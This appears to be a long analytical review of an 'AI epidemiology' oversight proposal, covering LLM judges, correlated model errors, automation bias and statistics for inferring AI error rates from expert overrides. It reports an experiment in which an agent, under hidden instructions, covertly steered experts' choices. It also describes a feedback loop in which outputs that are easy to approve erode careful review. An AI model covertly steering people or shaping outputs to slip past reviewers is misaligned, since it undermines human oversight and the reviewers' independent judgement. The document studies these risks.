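The most informative case is the woman with the narrowed angle, the only patient for whom the consultant overrode GPT-5. GPT-5 recommended laser treatment, but the consultant wanted a further examination before deciding between the laser and sending her back to a community optometrist. The system had rated GPT-5's answer high on both alignment and accuracy.

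In the first version, an output's provisional reliability is the lower of those two ratings. This answer would therefore have counted as highly reliable, and by default the doctor would have seen no warning. Tempest-Walters reasonably takes the disagreement as a sign that the ratings need calibration, but the ratings failed to predict the only override in the study.

He also describes the summaries as "lossless", since the consultant accepted all nine, but the system's summary of the request about the child left out the original's statements that the optic discs looked normal and that the history contained no red flags. Both facts bear on whether the child had raised pressure in the skull, which GPT-5 recommended ruling out.

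A smaller problem is that Tempest-Walters says he uploaded 15 clinical guidelines, but his own list has 12 guidance documents and GPT-5's three answers. The system needed the answers to rate them, but a tool that searches everything it has been given could find support for an answer in the answer itself.

### The chess position

The chess demonstration, in which GPT-2 suggested moving a pawn that White didn't have, tested even less of the system. Tempest-Walters, a strong club player, supplied the ratings himself. The record also lists 165 similar cases with 85% consensus among experts, but he states in a footnote that he simulated both numbers to illustrate what a working database might contain.

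The chess engine Stockfish confirmed the human's correction, but anyone who knows the rules can reject an illegal move. AI epidemiology is supposed to learn from past overrides, and this case had none.

### Nineteen rheumatology patients

The published version contains a more substantial demonstration, which reuses material from a German study. Labinsky, Nagler and colleagues invented 20 patients for *Vignette-based comparative analysis of ChatGPT and specialist treatment decisions for rheumatic patients* (2024) and collected treatment plans for them from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists at a university hospital in Würzburg. Tempest-Walters used 19 of the patients, which gave him 57 sets of plans. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the LLM judge, scored each set twice.

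He reports that Gemini reproduced its policy and evidential alignment scores from one run to the next. For risk level, the two runs agreed 88% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was only 0.16.

Both figures can be true if nearly every case received the same risk level. Suppose that both runs gave 49 of the 57 outputs the most common rating, and agreed on a different rating for one more. They split on the remaining seven, of which the first run gave three the common rating and the second run gave it to the other four. They would then agree on 50 outputs, or 87.7%. But the first run would have used the common rating 52 times and the second 53 times, so two raters with those habits would agree 85.4% of the time by luck:

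$$\kappa = \frac{0.877 - 0.854}{1 - 0.854} \approx 0.16$$

So the 88% is much less impressive than it sounds. But the sample also gave Gemini few chances to tell one risk level from another, so the low kappa doesn't prove that its risk ratings are erratic. A fairer test would mix these patients with routine ones, such as the man with the scratched cornea.

The 57 outputs also give only 19 distinct situations to rate for risk. Risk level is supposed to depend on the patient's situation, not on the quality of the advice, so all three outputs for a patient should get the same rating.

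### Why the board led on only one score

Gemini scored the specialist board highest on policy alignment but not on evidential alignment. The German study offers a likely explanation for both results.

The language models made recommendations that conflicted with official guidance. GPT-4 repeatedly listed hydroxychloroquine as an option for rheumatoid arthritis, although the European guideline reserves it for patients who can't take the alternatives. It also recommended baricitinib for a patient with breast cancer and a blood clot, despite warnings from the European regulator. The board avoided mistakes like these, so a judge who compares conclusions with official guidance should prefer the board's.

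Evidential alignment concerns an output's factual claims, and the board made few, so the judge had much less to confirm than it did for the models. The board's specialists wrote for colleagues, and their typical plan was about 217 characters long, compared with 1,352 for GPT-3.5 and 2,275 for GPT-4. The models often explained in general terms why a drug works for a disease. Such statements are easy to support, even if the drug is wrong for the patient.

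The board's best remarks may even have counted against it. One patient with inflamed blood vessels had an unusual combination of antibodies, and the board pointed out that drug abuse could explain the combination. Labinsky and colleagues praise this as critical thinking, but a judge searching treatment guidelines might find nothing to support it.

The policy and evidence scores can also differ when a guideline is out of date. For a patient with systemic sclerosis, the guideline in force dated from 2017 and didn't include several newer drugs that have since proved effective. Both the board and the models chose newer drugs. A judge could reasonably give those choices a lower score for policy and a higher one for evidence.

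Four rheumatologists had already rated the same plans without being told who wrote them. They preferred the board's plan in 110 of 160 choices. On a five-point scale, their median rating for the logic of the justification was about 4.4 for the board, 3.5 for GPT-3.5 and 3.6 for GPT-4. Logic and evidential support aren't quite the same, but the rheumatologists clearly rated the board's reasoning higher than Gemini's evidential scores would suggest.

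Their ratings are a weak standard, though. The four rheumatologists agreed on the best first-line plan no more than chance would predict (kappa of −0.03), and the length of the models' answers may have revealed their source. Even so, Tempest-Walters could compare Gemini's score for each output with the rheumatologists' ratings of it, since Labinsky and colleagues offer their raw data on request. This would be a small test of whether Gemini's scores match those of independent experts, whereas scoring the outputs twice tests only whether its scores are consistent.

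### Consistent and wrong

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small language models score 300 answers three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated only weakly with the average of nine human raters, at 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.34 for Qwen. LLaMA was the more consistent model but the worse judge, and it scored answers an average of 23 points too high on a 100-point scale.

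Gemini 2.5 Pro is a far more capable model and would probably do better. But running it twice can't show that, as Zhu (2026) explains in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Repeating the same prompt measures only the randomness in how a model generates text. To learn about the judge, researchers need to test it on cases with known answers or vary the wording of its instructions.

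In Zhu's own experiment, where the correct verdicts were known, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against lists of ten points that each answer might contain. It rejected only 0.1% of the points that were present but gave credit for 10.4% of those that were missing. Running it twice without the known verdicts would not have revealed this leniency. For a hospital, leniency is the dangerous kind of error because it lets bad advice through.

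### A language model judging language models

Tempest-Walters's judge, Gemini, is itself a language model, so if it has the same wrong information about a drug as GPT-4, it may rate GPT-4's mistake as well-supported.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. Using one model's answers to mark another's overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the marker, especially those from the same company.

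Adding more judges helps less than one would hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

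Some of those errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included questions that divided them. This is little reassurance in a hospital, where minority opinions can matter. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the examiners split, none of the models reproduced the minority examiner's reading. Three leading models agreed with one another much more closely (alpha of 0.77) than the examiners did (0.36), mostly because they converged on the majority view.

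A different type of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two models built for making decisions, and found that the two types tended to make the same errors. Two decision models are too few to establish whether this holds in general.

Unlike most of these models, the judge in Tempest-Walters's design can look up the relevant guidelines. This should help it catch errors that the guidelines plainly address, such as recommending hydroxychloroquine too early. It will help less when the guidelines don't mention a patient's problem, which is when a doctor most needs a second opinion.

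### The planned tests

Tempest-Walters plans to hold the judge to minimum levels of reliability and to test it for bias. In the first version, the thresholds were an ICC of 0.5 to show feasibility, 0.7 for immediate use and 0.9 for excellent reliability.

Fixed thresholds like these are easy to pass or fail by accident, because reliability figures depend on how varied the cases are. Zhu simulated a judge with a constant error rate of 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality, and a common reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. An institution that tests its judge on a mixture of excellent and terrible outputs could clear the threshold even if the judge can't tell good advice from mediocre advice. The institution should therefore report the spread of the cases along with the coefficient, and how often the judge accepts bad outputs and rejects good ones.

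The bias tests should cover length, given what happened to the rheumatology board. An engineer could pad a short plan with true but irrelevant statements and see whether its evidential score rises. She could also check whether the judge favours models from its own company, and whether its scores change when she rewords its instructions.

The first version set out three stages of research, starting with the eye study. The second stage would use the system on at least 500 cases and track the outcomes, to find out whether override patterns emerge and whether adjusting the ratings in light of earlier overrides improves them. The third would extend the system to several professions and institutions, with oversight in real time. In the published version, Tempest-Walters says more clearly that researchers should establish that the scores are reliable before looking for links between scores and outcomes.

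The published version also specifies a statistical test of non-inferiority, which needs about 500 interactions in each professional domain. Companies use this method in drug trials to show that a new drug is not much worse than an established one. Here the measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as an output with a low rating, above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

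The framework passes if its AUC is less than 0.05 below that of the method it is compared with. Formally, the data have to rule out

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{comparison}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{framework}} \ge 0.05$$

To estimate the uncertainty, the analyst draws many random samples from the interactions and recalculates both AUCs each time. DeLong's test serves as a check. The plan also includes the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which limits false positives from running several tests. With three tests, the smallest p-value must be no higher than 0.05/3, the next 0.05/2 and the largest 0.05.

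Whether 500 interactions are enough depends on how often the judge gives low ratings. Suppose the two methods are equally good, with AUCs of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.8 between their errors. If the judge rates 100 of the 500 outputs low, the framework would pass a single test at the 5% level nearly nine times out of ten. If the judge rates only 25 low, the framework would fail more often than not, despite being just as good. The rheumatology demonstration shows that lopsided ratings are a realistic worry.

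The more serious problem is that the test measures how well each method predicts the judge's own score. If Gemini gives a high score to baricitinib for a patient with cancer, a method gets credit for predicting that high score. Passing would show that the framework can predict the judge's scores almost as well as the alternative can, which is useful if those scores are right, but it would not show that they are right.

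A stronger test would keep the same design and change the target to something the judge doesn't control, such as the verdict of two experts who haven't seen its scores, or whether the patient returned to hospital. Overrides in live use could also be the target, provided the scores don't influence them. Using expert verdicts would make the test more expensive, because 500 blind reviews take a lot of time.

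### Other limits and later work

Tempest-Walters acknowledges most of these gaps. He notes that the eye study had only three cases and one expert, and that a purpose-built system might perform differently from NotebookLM. He also says the study couldn't test patterns across many cases, predict outcomes or show that results carry over from one profession to another. The published version adds that the judge's reliability at scale still needs validation.

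His plan for early adopters is in tension with that last point. He expects institutions to want benefits within months, so the system would show provisional reliability ratings from the first output, before it has any data on overrides or outcomes. The first doctors to use the system would therefore be relying on ratings that come entirely from the judge, its least tested part.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have independently replicated the proposal or published a reply to it. The closest work is a separate attempt to apply disease surveillance to AI. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues divide the life of an AI hazard into six phases, much as health agencies track an epidemic, and try to infer the current phase from a public database of AI incidents. For self-driving cars, they could check the result against accident reports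 that companies must file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles.

The two sources agreed on the phase barely more often than chance (kappa of 0.062). Public incident reports are much cruder than records of expert decisions, since they depend on what journalists notice and how widely people use a product, so Tempest-Walters's records could do better. But when experts read the same self-driving data, they found turning points that the statistics had not shown. A hospital that adopts his system would therefore be wise to have clinicians examine the underlying cases as well as the totals.

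## Do experts catch the AI's errors and judge independently?

Experts catch some of an AI's errors but miss many, and the AI often influences their judgement more than they realise. This is a problem for any record of expert review, because an expert who carelessly accepts bad advice leaves the same entry as one who checks good advice and agrees with it.

Missing an error and failing to judge independently are different problems. A doctor who accepts a dangerous dose from the AI has missed an error. If she would accept whichever of two safe, reasonable doses it suggested, she isn't judging independently. Automation bias helps explain missed errors, since it can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, or to overlook a problem because the AI gave no warning. But experts also defer to the AI when nothing contradicts its advice.

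### Analysts and a hidden coin flip

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested whether experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions, as is usually assumed (Anthropic, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, 2026). The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from correlations. Each spent about an hour analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had raised farms' productivity, then recommend whether to expand or end it.

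The task required five decisions, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026) lists in *AI advice and expert judgment*:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Compare levels of productivity, adjusting for other differences | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
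| Farms to assess | All members | Only farms enrolled in the programme |
| Weighting | By each farm's production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the programme | Expand it |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the participants guessed that the agent had these instructions.

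On the first four decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. The effect of the coin flip on the choice of option A was therefore about

$$P(A \mid \text{agent favours } A) - P(A \mid \text{agent favours } B) \approx 0.86 - 0.14 = 0.72$$

In other words, at least 72% of these decisions would have gone the other way if the coin had landed differently.

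The German site KIberblick reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) that the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position in 77% of the decisions. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Much of the agent's influence therefore came from giving experts an opinion when they had none. But when participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

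The agent's preference had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, raising the chance of a match by 17 percentage points, which could be luck (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the four earlier coin flips were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. An expert can therefore make the final decision herself and still have little influence over it. It makes sense that the earlier flips mattered, because the choice of measure and method affects the estimated benefit, and the cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3–4% before it would expand the programme.

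The result has limits. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, although a flexible analysis is unlikely to explain an effect this large. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience as analysts. They also worked on a single task with synthetic data, alongside an agent instructed to take sides.

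Ordinary agents have preferences too, though. An agent without those instructions chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Suppose two analysts each follow their agent 86% of the time. If both agents favour the same option, the analysts will agree about 76% of the time ($0.86^2 + 0.14^2$), even if neither has an opinion of her own. A manager who asked both for advice could easily mistake this for independent confirmation. (The true figure may be lower with an agent that doesn't argue so hard for one side.)

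### Why written reasons are weak evidence

After the task, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent.

This is bad news for anyone who wants to use written reasons to check whether an expert thought for herself. An auditor who reads a reason should update her opinion according to Bayes' rule:

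$$\frac{P(\text{independent} \mid \text{reason})}{P(\text{deferred} \mid \text{reason})} = \frac{P(\text{reason} \mid \text{independent})}{P(\text{reason} \mid \text{deferred})} \times \frac{P(\text{independent})}{P(\text{deferred})}$$

If an expert who deferred is as likely to write a good reason as one who worked through the problem, a good reason gives the auditor no evidence about whether the expert judged independently. An agent that supplies good arguments with its advice brings those two probabilities closer together.

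Herdagdelen and colleagues can't tell how many participants repeated their agent's arguments because they were persuaded, which would be reasonable, and how many just went along. But participants whose agent favoured the opposite option mostly accepted its arguments too. The participants' reasons therefore explain why an option was acceptable, but not why they chose it over the alternative. A record would be more informative if it also included the AI's arguments and what the expert thought before reading them.

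Both options in the trial were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the trial doesn't show that experts miss errors. The same analysts might well have rejected an invented figure or a wrong formula.

The available figures on errors favour using the agent. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. Analyses done with AI also took less time, with a median of 65 minutes instead of 90. But the coin flips determined what the agent favoured, not who had an agent, and the article doesn't say how the researchers chose the people who worked without one, so some of the difference may come from the people. Even if it all comes from the agent, the reason may be that the agent writes better code, not that experts catch its mistakes.

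### Doctors and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether experts catch an AI's errors. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. They call the participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Participants learned at the start that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

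In fact, the researchers had edited the AI's advice so that it got worse over time. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy with the AI's advice fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Half the participants had to classify each recording alone before seeing the AI's answer, and their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly. Bad advice is therefore a better explanation for the decline than tiredness or harder recordings.

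Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, rising to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Participants who gave their own answer first became less confident in those answers, even though the answers were no worse. The researchers tentatively suggest that these participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI.

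### Does deciding first help?

Requiring experts to decide before they see the AI's answer, a popular remedy for automation bias, didn't work here. On the last ten recordings, participants who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The AI was wrong about all ten, so anyone who switched to its answer gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. With only 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the 13-point difference could be luck, so the experiment is better evidence that deciding first didn't help than that it did harm.

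By contrast, Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. The results may differ because deciding first helps only experts who have good reason to trust their own answer. Participants in the heart-sound study rated their skill at listening to hearts as average, and few were cardiologists. Someone unsure of her first answer may readily abandon it for the answer of an AI reported to be 96% accurate.

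Deciding first can still help the institution, even if it doesn't help the doctor. If a doctor is right with probability $p$, the AI is right with probability $q$, and their errors are independent, they disagree about a yes-or-no question with probability

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q$$

A doctor who is right 75% of the time would disagree with the AI in 30% of cases when the AI's accuracy was 90%, and in 45% when it fell to 60%. Over ten recordings, her disagreements would rise from three to four or five, which she might not notice. But 24 such doctors would disagree with the AI about 72 times in the first block of 240 judgements and about 108 times in the second. Software that compared their first answers with the AI's could flag the increase while the doctors still trusted the AI. Their final answers would give a weaker signal, because some doctors would have switched to match the AI.

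### Teachers and a wrong mark

People might defer to advice from a colleague as readily as to advice from a machine. To test this, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave teachers identical wrong marks and changed only the label saying where the marks came from.

In a study reported by Silicon Canals, 1,339 working teachers in Greece each saw an exercise in their own subject with a recommended mark of five. Some exercises had four of five answers correct and deserved an eight, so the recommendation was harsh. Others had one correct answer and deserved a two, so it was generous. The researchers told some teachers that the recommendation came from an AI and others that it came from a person, then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

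Monash University's *AI blind spot* reports that teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark if they thought an AI had given it. According to Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, the gap between the teacher's mark and the fair one was 22% larger when they thought the mark was an AI's. A larger gap means that teachers corrected less, although Parker takes it to mean that they intervened more against the AI. The absolute difference may be small. If teachers left a colleague's mark one point away from the fair mark, they would leave an AI's about 1.2 points away.

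The result is still worrying because the teachers could count the correct answers, knew the subject, and were free to change the mark. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the teachers also said they distrusted AI, so reviewers' stated trust in a system may not predict how they will treat its errors.

The label doesn't always matter, however. In *Do as AI say*, an earlier experiment on chest X-rays, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians diagnostic advice that was sometimes wrong. Wrong advice made their diagnoses less accurate whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice, so replacing the AI with a second doctor wouldn't necessarily remove it.

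### Training, scepticism and expertise

Teaching experts about AI's weaknesses doesn't reliably protect them from automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which physicians could choose whether to consult a language model. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, all 44 had completed 20 hours of training on how such models work and how to spot their errors. Half then received error-free suggestions for six cases, while the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six. AI-Rx concludes that the training didn't prevent the bias.

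That is true, but every participant had the training, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. *The harsh verdict gets a pass* cites more direct evidence from Puppart and Aru, who found that a short course on AI did not reduce over-reliance.

Scepticism may be more useful than general knowledge. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions. Some had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, and those attitudes predicted missed errors better than any demographic characteristic. The sceptics caught more errors. This could be consistent with the grading experiment, despite the apparent conflict, because a sceptical person may catch more errors than a trusting one and still be more lenient with an AI than with a colleague.

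Expertise in the task can also help, though people may get less done. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports on 20 professionals who used the same AI agent on a large American company's data-science test for job applicants. Participants who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Those with more expertise more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's work, so they finished less.

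In the coin-flip trial, experience, education and self-rated expertise gave no reliable protection, but with 50 participants the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Its choices also had no wrong answer, and expertise probably helps more in recognising an invalid solution than in choosing between two valid ones.

### When people and AI do better together

A reviewer can make an AI's output worse by rejecting good advice. Suppose the AI is right with probability $q$. The reviewer corrects a share $c$ of its wrong outputs and spoils a share $s$ of its right ones. The accuracy after review is

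$$q(1-s) + (1-q)c$$

so review improves on the AI alone only if

$$\frac{c}{s} > \frac{q}{1-q}$$

A reviewer improves on the accuracy of an AI that is right half the time if the share of wrong outputs she corrects is larger than the share of right outputs she makes wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the first share must be more than nine times the second.

In the heart-sound experiment, human review lowered accuracy when the AI was performing well and only partly made up for its errors when it was failing. On the first ten recordings, the AI was right 90% of the time, but participants who saw its advice were right only 81% of the time. They must have rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct advice, depending on how often they caught its one error. On the later recordings, they were more accurate than the failing AI but less accurate than participants working alone.

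A hospital may still want a review that lowers average accuracy, because some errors are more serious than others. Suppose that correcting a dangerous recommendation prevents twenty times as much harm as a needless change causes. A reviewer of the 90% accurate AI then does more good than harm if the share of wrong outputs she corrects is more than 0.45 times the share of right outputs she spoils.

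A broader 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, fits this picture. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, and the results were better for creating content. The experiments predate today's models, which are better than people at many more tasks, so the average may now be less favourable to human review.

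*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the critics' argument that if an AI consistently outperforms doctors, adding a doctor just adds noise. The argument is strong for narrow tasks where the AI's lead is well established. It is weaker where a model might deteriorate unnoticed, because average performance in last year's validation is a poor guide to this month's errors.

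Human expertise remains valuable in less routine work. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared ways of checking whether published social science could be reproduced. Teams of people with AI assistance did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams working without AI.

AI can also catch problems that doctors miss. HealthDay's *AI enabled stethoscope detects more valvular heart disease cases* (2026) reports a study of 357 patients aged 50 or over who were at risk of heart disease. Primary care providers detected 92.3% of significant valve disease with an AI-enabled stethoscope and 46.2% with an ordinary one. Those percentages match twelve and six patients out of thirteen, so there may have been few cases. A more sensitive test can also produce more false alarms. Still, a tool that points a doctor to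 a murmur she hadn't heard gives her something to investigate, unlike a tool that only agrees or disagrees with her.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether review is working. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study by Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people checked an AI's answers, some with help from an AI assistant. Overall accuracy was 62.5% without help and 61.7% or 64.5% with it, depending on the assistant. But where the AI was wrong, help reduced the share of errors that people caught from 36.7% to 20.6%. The overall figures hid this drop because people did better on the other cases. An institution should therefore measure how often its reviewers catch the AI's errors separately from their overall accuracy.

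### Does overseeing AI make experts worse at it?

The experiments so far lasted a few hours at most, but professionals may work with AI for years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails.

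AI agents make the problem harder because they take many steps quickly. A programmer supervising one has to follow its plan, tool use and code, and approve actions along the way. After dozens of harmless requests, she may approve the next without reading it. If she also stops writing code herself, she may gradually lose the ability to tell whether the agent's code is good.

Mitchell and colleagues present an argument rather than an experiment, and some of their evidence is thin, such as programmers' own accounts of losing concentration and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. Stronger evidence comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which these doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before they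 had access to the AI to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the decline, but it measured a skill that matters to patients.

A loss of skill could also affect the AI. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train the AI on them, tired reviewers will reward outputs that are easy to approve, such as confident summaries that leave out awkward details. Such outputs would make careful review less likely, so the next round of approvals would be even less reliable. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk but don't show that it has happened.

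They propose six kinds of support:

| Support | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own decision before seeing the AI's | Prevent the AI's answer from becoming the starting point |
| Decision design | The agent asks for approval only when an action needs human judgement | Save attention for important decisions |
| Behavioural monitoring | Software checks whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same | Detect declining attention |
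| Training and exercises | Reviewers regularly do the task without AI | Preserve skill |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks | Limit fatigue |
| Role design | Reviewers gain nothing from approving an output | Remove the incentive to approve |

The heart-sound results, published three months later, are a reason not to rely on recording decisions first. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several supports, and breaks and separate roles don't depend on reviewers noticing their own fatigue. Regular unaided work seems especially promising because it directly addresses the loss of practice and gives the institution judgements that the AI has not influenced. But it takes time, and patients could reasonably object to practice on cases where the AI is known to be better. Hospitals could use old cases instead.

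Monitoring has its own problems. Employers could use the data to judge staff performance, and reviewers who know that software is timing them may leave a document open longer without reading it.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for users to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. A second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Their reply to this is more convincing, because an explanation only helps a reviewer who still has the skill and energy to question it.

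### What reviewers need

Independent information is probably the most important condition for catching errors. The heart-sound participants had only the AI's verdict and the recording, which they found difficult to judge. A doctor who could also order an ultrasound of the heart would have a better way to settle a disagreement with the AI than deciding whether to trust herself or the machine. The information must also be independent of the AI's reasoning, so a justification written by the same model is a poor substitute.

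Reviewers need feedback to learn when to trust a system. The heart-sound participants judged 40 recordings without being told which answers were right, so they could notice the AI getting worse only by relying on their own judgment of the sounds. Feedback on real cases often arrives late or not at all, but a hospital can at least tell its radiologists what later scans and biopsies showed.

The case for giving experts time to check is less direct, since none of these experiments varied how much time they had. But the data-science experts who checked more finished less, so an employer who wants them to check has to accept slower work.

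Experts need the authority to overrule an AI, but authority alone is not enough. The Greek teachers left wrong marks in place even though they were free to change them. Overruling an AI can also carry a legal risk. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who reject an AI's advice could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Doctors who know this have a reason to accept advice they doubt.

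The family doctor who sent her patient to physiotherapy could work under most of these conditions. She can examine his back before she opens the AI's recommendation, and her clinic can give her enough time and support her if she disagrees with it. Good feedback is harder to get, because in six weeks she will learn whether he has improved, but not how he would have done if she had sent him to the surgeon.

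## What does an override reveal about the AI?

An override shows that an expert disagreed with an AI system, but the mistake may be the expert's. In two recent studies of a language model in Kenyan clinics, most of the advice that clinicians clearly rejected was sound. An institution therefore can't infer an AI's error rate from the override rate alone. It also needs to know how often its experts reject wrong outputs and how often they reject correct ones.

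### From overrides to errors

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Experts reject half of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Expert rejects | Expert accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Correct outputs | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 50 of the 140 overrides (36%) mark real errors, and the experts miss another 50 errors. The override rate of 14% is fairly close to the true error rate of 10% only by coincidence. If the AI made no errors, experts with the same habits would still override 10% of its outputs.

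Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate and gave a correction, which now bears the names of Rogan and Gladen. Let $p$ be the AI's true error rate, $Se$ the share of wrong outputs that experts reject, and $Sp$ the share of correct outputs that they accept. The override rate $q$ is then

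$$q = p\,Se + (1-p)(1-Sp)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1} = \frac{0.14 + 0.90 - 1}{0.50 + 0.90 - 1} = 0.10$$

The correction fails when $Se + Sp = 1$. Experts then reject correct and wrong outputs at the same rate, so their overrides contain no information about the error rate.

The institution has to measure its reviewers' accuracy separately and precisely, for example by giving them cases with known answers. If it believed its reviewers rejected 12% of correct outputs instead of 10%, it would estimate the AI's error rate at 5%. If it believed they rejected 5%, it would estimate 20%. Even with exact figures for the reviewers, chance variation in 1,000 outputs leaves a margin of error in the estimate of about five percentage points either way.

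Checking only the overrides won't supply these figures. A senior doctor who re-examined all 140 would find that 50 were justified, but she wouldn't learn about the 50 errors among the accepted outputs. Medical researchers face the same problem when they confirm a diagnosis only in people who test positive, a situation Walter considers in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*. The remedy is to check some accepted outputs too.

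The correction also assumes that reviewers are as accurate in real work as they were when the institution measured them, but their accuracy can change with what the screen displays and how much is at stake.

### Visible scores

In the AI epidemiology proposal, experts see the alignment scores an LLM judge has given an output. A low score may lead an expert to reject an output she would otherwise have accepted, and her override will seem to confirm the score that prompted it. Tempest-Walters acknowledges this observer effect and therefore plans to validate the scores mainly against later outcomes.

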